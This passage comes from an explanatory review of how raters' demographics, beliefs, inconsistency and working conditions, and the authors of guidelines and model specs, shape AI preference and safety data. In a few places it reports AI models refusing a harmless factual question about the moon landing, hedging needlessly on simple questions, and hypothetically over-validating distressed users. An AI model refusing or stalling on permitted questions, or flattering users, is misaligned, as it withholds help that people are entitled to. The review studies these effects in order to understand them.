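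In the main part of DICES, every rater saw every item, so the differences can't come from who rated which items. But DICES records only demographic categories, so it can't show whether a group difference comes from shared experience, shared beliefs or something else the group's members have in common. Such differences may also be hard to find in safety ratings. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared five datasets and found a weak demographic signal in DICES but stronger ones in ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, politeness and doctors' communication with patients.

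### What people ask, and which models they like

Safety raters judge conversations that others wrote, but raters who write their own prompts can influence the data twice, first by choosing the subject and then by choosing the answer they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded both choices.

The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The samples from the United States and Britain roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies and set quotas so that a few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The full sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

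Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good.

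People's backgrounds had some influence on the subjects they raised. The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each one. About 11% of the links tested were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

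Model rankings also differed by the raters' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These differences are harder to interpret than the DICES results because people in different regions talked about different things, and some models did much better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation, but they could not assign the topics. Rankings based on 100 randomly drawn people were also noisy, so a difference of a few places may mean little.

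The researchers found clusters of nearly identical questions from different people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters, which suggests that choice of topic does not fully explain the differences.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group picking one model for everyone. The non-White population was worse off when 100 White Americans chose than when a representative 100 did, although the average across the whole population looked better. Even the best-liked model had at most a 45% chance of being an American participant's favorite among the four shown.

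### When the answers are too much alike

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show how the choice of candidate answers can hide raters' values. In their example, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the data won't show that the two groups differ.

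The formula that connects scores with choices makes the problem precise. Suppose a rater's score for an answer has two parts, its general quality q and its fit with the rater's values. Let v be how religious the answer is, from 0 to 1, and w how much the rater wants that, with a negative w for someone who dislikes it. Then r = q + wv, and the gap that determines the choice is

r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + w(v₁ − v₂)

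When the answers are equally religious, the last term is zero, so w has no effect on the choice. If two answers are equally good but one is fully religious and the other fully secular, 88% of raters with a w of 2 pick the religious one, compared with 12% of raters with a w of −2. If the answers differ in religiousness by only 0.1, the shares picking the more religious one are 55% and 45%, and a researcher would need about 390 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

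To find out how much real answers differ, Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and showed each person a random 20. Each prompt came with two answers that leaned towards opposite values, one that balanced them and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and physical and economic security, which the researchers label "survival", versus self-expression.

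In every country, people's choices spread across all four combinations of these values. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

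The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much people vary. Each person's score on a contrast rests on roughly seven choices, if the prompts were evenly divided, so even people with identical values would get scattered scores. The models' scores average over more prompts. But this noise would not explain why all the models leaned towards the same side while people's scores centered near the balanced position.

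It also wouldn't explain what happened when a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, as it might for a rater to compare. On average, only 15% of these sets had an answer with traditional values, and 30% had one with survival values. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training could pick up values from ordinary sets of answers. An AI judge acted as a rater who cared only about one value, such as tradition, and chose whichever answer to each PRISM prompt fitted it better. Models fine-tuned on these choices hardly moved towards the value when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even when the sampling covered 21 different models. When the candidates were deliberately varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models fitted the value better than the original in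 about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

This result strengthens the case that raters' values matter, because it explains why ordinary preference data might hide them. Two raters who would disagree about religion, family or authority may look interchangeable after a thousand comparisons of similar answers. The survey, by contrast, probably recorded more disagreement than a rater pool would show in routine work, because its answers were designed to divide people.

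The researchers used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 shared prompts, and the dataset records their backgrounds, so researchers can compare people on identical items. This is rarely possible with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which could help distinguish differences in values from inattention.

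### Why beliefs may be the better predictor

A demographic category can affect a rating only through something about the person, such as their knowledge, experience or beliefs. If the category predicts the relevant belief poorly, it will also predict the rating poorly.

Data from Sap and colleagues allow a rough check of whether raters' traits affected their ratings only through racist beliefs. If so, a trait's correlation with the ratings should equal its correlation with those beliefs multiplied by the beliefs' correlation with the ratings. Being Black rather than White had a correlation of −0.19 with racist beliefs, which had a correlation of −0.51 with how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. The product is 0.10, the same as the observed correlation between race and the ratings. For political leaning, the predicted correlation is −0.36 and the observed one is −0.37. For gender,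 the predicted correlation is 0.07 and the observed one is 0.16, so women's higher ratings must also have some other source.

These matches fit the idea that race and politics mattered here mainly through beliefs about racism, but they don't prove it, because an unmeasured trait could explain both the beliefs and the ratings. The measures also overlap in content. The racism scale includes the statement that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with the first will almost certainly find the second less offensive. The attitude questions also came after the posts, so the ratings may have influenced the answers.

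General opinions predict raters' labels less well than beliefs about the item being rated. Before their conversations, PRISM participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety in a language model. Kirk and colleagues found that these answers were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing a model. Anyone selecting raters by questionnaire would therefore need to ask about beliefs relevant to the task, such as views on religion for conversations about grief or on free speech for hateful posts.

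Demographic categories can also stand in for how people entered the study. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on Community Alignment and found that the models predicted less educated raters' choices unusually badly when those choices were not in the training data. The gap may reflect recruitment rather than education, because nearly all of these raters joined in a second wave that aimed to bring in people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the raters' English or choice of topics that would explain the result. The same problem could affect other group comparisons, including the finding by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, that men in the United States and Germany rated the same answers as less toxic than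 women did.

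## The view that group identity explains little and many ratings are unstable

The average ratings of two groups can differ even when individual ratings overlap so much that knowing a rater's group barely helps predict their rating. Skeptics therefore doubt that labels reflect the outlook of a demographic group. Some also argue that many ratings don't express a settled judgment.

### Significant but small differences

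Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, concluded that it matters who annotates. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, after adjusting for other traits. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did, while women and men did not clearly differ. In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, and Black raters gave scores 0.13 points higher than White raters did.

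In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) asked how much of the variance in ratings such traits explain. They analyzed ten datasets, including POPQUORN, the larger study by Sap and colleagues, and a toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues. They added a survey about the 2012 US presidential election for comparison.

| What people rated or chose | Variance explained by their traits |
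|---|---|
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 2.9% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues) | 4.5% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% |

The last three rows include attitudes as well as demographics, so demographics alone would explain less. Together, the texts and the raters' recorded traits left 25% to 70% of the variance in ratings unexplained. Hu and Collier note that some of this remainder may reflect beliefs and experiences that nobody measured, rather than noise.

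The statistical significance of some POPQUORN differences may also be overstated. Pei and Jurgens's regression has a term for each comment but none for each rater, so it treats one person's 50 ratings as independent. If any two ratings by the same person have correlation ρ, the standard errors for group differences should be larger by a factor of √(1 + 49ρ). If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 3.3, and the gap between the youngest raters and those in their early sixties would no longer be significant at the usual threshold.

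Group differences don't always come from different values. POPQUORN includes a reading test with right answers, scored out of 100, and people with graduate degrees scored 6 points higher than people with only a high school education. Some gaps in subjective ratings could also come from differences in reading or attention.

### From group averages to individuals

Treating what is true of a group's average as true of its members is called the ecological fallacy, a problem that the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950. A made-up example shows how large the gap between the two can be. Suppose two groups of 200 people rate the same comment. Group A averages 3.2 and group B 2.8, and the standard deviation within each group is 1 point. The difference of 0.4 is four times its standard error, so chance alone would produce one this large less than once in 10,000 studies. Each group's average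 is 0.2 points from the overall average, so

share of variance explained by group = 0.2² / (0.2² + 1²) = 3.8%

Guessing the overall average for every rating would give a typical error of 1.02 points. Knowing each person's group would reduce it only to 1.00. A random member of group A would rate the comment higher than a random member of group B about 61% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

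In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps predict their ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans to train a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled raters among the groups. Adding the real groups did not significantly improve predictions over the original model or the shuffled one. For women's ratings, the accuracy scores were 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones.

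The original model had already learned each rater's habits, so this experiment shows only that group identity added no predictive value beyond a rater's own record. Group identity might still help predict the ratings of someone new.

### A profile or a record

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this possibility in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and the main part of DICES, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained a Llama model to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

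When the training data included a person's other ratings, that person's ID improved the model's predictions far more than demographics did. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For people with no ratings in the training data, demographics barely helped.

Among familiar raters, demographics improved predictions mainly for those whose combination of traits was unique in the data. For example, 17 of the offensiveness raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree, so the model could use his profile as an ID. Predictions for people with common profiles did not consistently improve. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had more distinctive experiences. They also cite a study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics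 improved predictions and IDs did not, so the result may depend on the dataset and the type of model.

The success of the IDs counts against the view that ratings are mostly noise, because a model can learn a person's rating habits only if that person rates somewhat consistently. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found the same pattern with another method. They had a language model write a short description of a person's values from some of that person's ratings. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. In four large datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. Demographics added little, except in a survey of political opinions.

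Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters with similar value descriptions. In DICES, two clusters were enough to keep 60% of the useful information about raters, so raters did fall into groups, though not demographic ones. But the clusters may not reflect values alone. A rater who calls nearly everything unsafe is easy to predict, whether the reason is a strong belief about harm or a habit of clicking "unsafe" when in doubt.

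### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered some political questions again months later, their answers were close to random. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this problem before deciding how to combine ratings. They distinguish four types of response. The examples given here are of one person scoring the same exchange more than once in PRISM.

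| Type | What happens | Example, scored out of 100 | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
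| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, or the task is faulty | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Checking whether raters are consistent won't reveal every problem. Two raters may each be consistent but understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Their disagreement would look like a difference in preferences even though they were answering different questions.

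### How often raters contradict themselves

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. However, only 65 of the 136 had the same message and the same answer. The answers in the other 71 differed at least slightly, so a rater could reasonably score them differently.

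They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. These pairs probably include different models' answers to the same message, since PRISM participants scored several answers side by side and a related check in the appendix covers 43,933 pairs. Participants were there to express preferences between answers, so different scores for such a pair may not show inconsistency.

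The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the message, the answer and the model were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, partly because their test was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They looked only at inconsistent cases, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

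The same exchange may deserve different scores in different settings. For example, a plain greeting could look good next to a confused reply but dull next to a warmer one.

The second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated how harmful prompts to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that up to 100 people had rated. They judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. Across these three, 71% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

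In the other four pairs, the researchers expected raters to find one prompt worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In about 8% of the paired scores, the prompt expected to be worse scored lower by more than 15 points. Overall, 240 of the 673 paired scores differed by at least 15 points, which the paper counts as a 36% inconsistency rate. But about 106 of these came from raters who gave the worse prompt the higher score, as expected. The three equivalent pairs are therefore better evidence of instability, though there are only three, and a single researcher judged them equivalent.

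In *PluriHarms*, predictions tailored to individual raters were more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which gives some reason to trust the ratings.

### How unstable ratings can push a result one way

Random errors cancel out in a large pool of ratings only if they are balanced around the right answer, and on a scale with fixed ends they often aren't. Suppose careful raters would give a prompt 90 out of 100 for harm, but one rating in five is a random number from 0 to 100. Random numbers on this scale average 50, so the prompt's average falls to 82. In the same way, a prompt that should get 10 would average 18, so very harmful prompts look milder than they are and harmless ones look worse.

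When raters compare two answers, random choices reduce the winner's margin but can't reverse the result on average. A shortcut that raters share can reverse it. Suppose 80% of ratings are careful, and 60% of those favor the shorter answer. If the other 20% come from raters who always pick the longer answer, the longer answer wins with 52% of all ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that instability makes harm ratings too lenient. They divided the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract gives 13.2 points as the shift from removing inconsistent raters.

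They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They tested this by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% would match the 17 prompts if the test covered about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 if it covered about 150. In the second case, removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

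The way they measured inconsistency is a bigger problem. For this analysis, they did not use repeated or reworded prompts. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance for random prompts rated by that person

A low ratio means the person gave similar scores to every prompt in the theme, but prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 100 to all five prompts in a theme has a ratio of 0 and an average of 100. Someone who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, because each is more harmful than the last, has a much higher ratio and an average of 60. The more discriminating rater would count as less consistent, and raters who count as consistent could look stricter even if everyone's judgments were stable.

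### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgment might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use "rater state" to mean a person's mood, attention and emotional control while rating. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them without reservation and delay practical advice.

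A small shift of this kind could matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of ratings and makes those ratings 15 percentage points more likely to favor the validating answer. If the two answers were otherwise tied, raters would choose the validating one 53% of the time. That gives it a reward advantage of 0.12, and with the β of 0.1 from the earlier example, training would turn even odds into odds of 3.3 to 1 in its favor. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

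This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from people who compare answers. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing content.
- The resulting style appears most strongly when users write about trauma, loneliness or loss, and least in neutral requests for information.
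- Models trained with raters who worked under different conditions differ most on such emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to advice when users are distressed.
- In borderline cases, such as a user mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive conversation over a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Outsiders can test the others on finished models, but a company might have made its model warmer on purpose. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

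### When small group differences matter

A trait that explains little about individual ratings can still have a large effect on pooled ones. In the earlier example, group membership explained 3.8% of the variance in single ratings. If a developer averages 25 ratings from each group, the variance from individual differences falls from 1 to 0.04. The variance between the groups is also 0.04, so group membership now explains half the variance in these averages. A reward model pools far more ratings, so the weak predictions in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments don't rule out a composition effect.

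As in the studies of judges, averaging over many items can hide large differences on a few. Suppose the two groups agree on 90% of items but differ by 1.2 points on the other 10%. The average difference over all items is then 0.12 points. A single term for group membership would explain about 0.3% of the variance over all items, but 26% on the contested items alone.

Real data show a similar contrast. In the larger study by Sap and colleagues, raters' traits explained 4.5% of the variance. In their first study, which used posts chosen for their anti-Black content, racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings had a correlation of −0.51, which corresponds to 26% of the variance. Orlikowski and colleagues also expected group information to help more when the texts are about those groups. They cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that people from some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to rate attacks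 on their own group as more toxic.

### Whom a consistency filter removes

If inconsistency were more common in some groups, removing inconsistent raters would change the makeup of the pool. Ghafouri and colleagues partly tested this by checking whether demographics, politics, psychological traits and online habits predicted the inconsistency ratio of 97 PluriHarms raters. They found little or no relationship, and their results for PRISM were similar. They did not report which groups their filter would remove raters from.

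With so few raters, the test could easily have missed a difference that matters. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, with a standard error of 0.024, so the difference could be due to chance. But the ratios varied little among raters, so 0.044 is about half of their standard deviation. If the difference is real, removing the less consistent half of the raters would remove about 60% of the women and 40% of the men.

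The filter would also remove lenient raters disproportionately, whatever their demographics, because people who rated the prompts as less harmful tended to have higher inconsistency ratios (a correlation of −0.65). If leniency is an honest view about harm, the filter would suppress that view.

Repeating identical items would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend doing this for 5% to 8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that the cheapest version would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

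## The view that the authors of the rules decide

On this view, raters mostly carry out the judgments of the people who select and instruct them. Raters with no settled opinion about which answer is better still have to choose, and their instructions are an obvious guide. Their own outlook matters mainly in cases the instructions don't cover.

### How OpenAI chose and steered its raters

The InstructGPT project is the best-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose its raters. Candidates marked which texts in a set were "sensitive", meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked sets of answers. The researchers had already done both tasks themselves, and looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments on each. They also graded how well candidates answered delicate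 prompts. Because the law did not allow OpenAI to hire by demographics, they asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge.

Such a test can strongly change the makeup of a pool, and the researchers control this effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the candidates agree with the researchers on 85% of comparisons and the other half on 65%. If everyone takes a test of 100 comparisons with a strict 75% cutoff, nearly all the like-minded candidates pass and about 2% of the others do, so an evenly split pool becomes 98% like-minded. OpenAI's cutoffs were flexible, so the real effect of its test was probably weaker.

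OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the researchers kept guiding the raters after hiring them, through written instructions, comments on specific examples, informal conversations and a shared chat room where they answered questions about difficult cases. The guidelines for the final evaluation allowed raters to choose a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

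InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" suggests that this was partly because the researchers had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They did not test this by training a model without the instruction.

One of their experiments suggests that the screening mattered less than it might seem. A separate group of raters, hired from the same vendors without screening, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another slightly more (77% of the time, compared with 73%). But the comparison was easy, since raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Two people with very different values could both prefer the model that did what the user asked. If the unscreened raters worked from the same guidelines, their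 agreement might also reflect those guidelines.

### How much the guidelines change the labels

Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions affect labels. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), Berlin and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, tested much longer instructions than raters usually get. They argue that a short definition of a category such as harassment leaves raters to fill the gaps with their own assumptions, so they replaced each short definition with a document containing required elements, decision steps, borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. People decide questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, and an AI model drafts the text and checks it for contradictions.

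In part of their study, they kept the rater fixed and changed only the definition. GPT-5.4 labeled 392 conversations under six definitions, four from published taxonomies and two from Cisco. For nonviolent crime, a broad category, any two definitions produced different labels for 21% to 59% of the conversations. For hate speech, which has clearer limits, any two differed on at most 2%. So who writes the definition can matter much more when the category is vague.

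Berlin and Swanda also gave the full documents to four people and compared three of them with three AI raters from different companies. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous about whether someone in the conversation was trying to cause or obtain harm.

| Category | Three people | Three AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

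Only the difference for nonviolent crime is large. The other two differences amount to about two and four conversations. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the AI raters. They found that people often filed a conversation under a neighboring category. People also reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the decision steps.

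Their explanation is that nobody can keep such long rules in mind, so people fall back on intuition. That is plausible, but they did not test a shorter document on a comparable group of people, so they can't show that length was the cause. The documents may also suit AI raters better, because Berlin and Swanda refined them by looking for passages that different models interpreted differently. The results still suggest that rule writers have more control when AI raters apply their rules, and that people use some discretion even with 300 lines of instructions.

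Principles do not always need to be detailed. *C3AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made an assistant relatively harmless. But specific principles gave the researchers finer control over its behavior.

### Who writes the specifications

Specifications can give rule writers more direct influence, because developers can train a model on the rules without human raters in between. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 names Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, as its primary author and credits Joe Carlsmith and other colleagues with parts of the text. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

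OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to its Model Spec, that dozens of employees have written parts of it, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Much of the text summarizes decisions that safety and policy teams had already made, so even a full list of authors would not identify everyone whose judgment is in the document. Outside input has come through feedback forms, published criticism and surveys. By February 2025, OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both its models' behavior and proposed rules.

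The rule writers also decide how much authority to give everyone else. Some rules in the Model Spec are fixed, while others are defaults that users or businesses can change. For instance, a user can override the default against abusive language by asking for a humorous roast.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains the revision. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had warned that a bare rule such as "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to make decisions that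 people should be able to debate. The new version is far more specific than that, but because it has fewer detailed rules than before, more depends on how the model interprets the values.

Written rules are at least easier to examine than thousands of separate ratings. Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that this helps the public understand and debate the values that go into a model. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues propose that the documents also record who supported each provision and which alternatives lost, since otherwise nobody can check whether the same group loses every time.

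A document can still be a poor guide to how a model behaves. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish among the position of a model's creators, the behavior they intend, and the behavior the model shows. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's behavior can differ from what the company intends, because training can lag behind a new version of the Model Spec, accidentally instill something contrary to it, or fail to cover unusual situations. To find out how much the authors matter, researchers need to train models on different authors' rules.

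### A constitution from the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with two constitutions in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults somewhat familiar with generative AI. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers could not balance it by race. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

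Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. The researchers then scored each statement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

They kept statements with a score of about 0.723 or higher. This is stricter than a majority vote, although Caputo describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score multiplies the shares of the two groups that agreed, and neither share can exceed 1, so a statement needed at least about 72.3% support in both groups. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.475 and fail, even though about 79% of all participants supported it. The formula protects the smaller group, but it also excludes most of the statements that divided the participants.

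The public supplied most of the content, but the researchers made many other editorial choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar suggestions and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

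Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, which a small group of developers had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Everything else was the same, including the base model, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

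The models performed almost identically in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. When people compared how harmful the models were, the scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means that one model would win about 53% of the comparisons. The paper doesn't make clear which model did better, because it labels the scores as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another.

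Other differences fitted the texts better. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined more often to express political opinions, probably because of the principles on impartiality. As a result, its answers were slightly less similar to the views of every American political group.

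This is good evidence that changing the rules can change a model's behavior in the intended direction, but weaker evidence about how much it matters who wrote them. Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the small differences could be due to chance. They also had no direct measure of whether a model followed a particular principle. And two documents can differ in wording and emphasis for reasons unrelated to who wrote them, so isolating the writers' effect would take a randomized comparison of many rule writers.

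### Asking the public about existing rules

OpenAI started from its own rules, the Model Spec, and looked for places where the public disagreed with them. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, mostly on subjects where people might reasonably want different behavior, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to it.

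People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show how well the Model Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without reading the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would help separate its effect from that of the earlier training.

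OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a reasoning model drafted others and tested whether they would improve agreement with participants. Some proposals clarified wording that already allowed what people wanted, while others would have changed a principle. Changes to the rules with the highest authority were the least likely to succeed.

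After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or because they were impractical. Reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether looser rules could allow mass political manipulation. OpenAI also noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. It did not check with participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant.

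Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of public participation. On its lower rungs, people can express their views, but those in power don't have to act on them. OpenAI's survey fits that description because the public influenced the text, but the company chose the prompts, interpreted the responses and made the final decisions.

### Judges, raters and the room for discretion

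Even rule writers with complete control over a document can't settle every case in advance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting discretion with that of judges. It draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which people must weigh against one another. "Protect privacy" and "be helpful" can both be sound principles and still support different answers.

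Courts have ways to control this kind of discretion. Judges usually explain important decisions and refer to earlier cases, and higher courts can overturn their rulings. Raters often just click on an answer, so the data record their choice without the reason. Each choice looks minor compared with a prison sentence, but a trained model can repeat a pattern from its raters' choices in millions of conversations. Legal precedents develop slowly, which gives other courts time to correct them.

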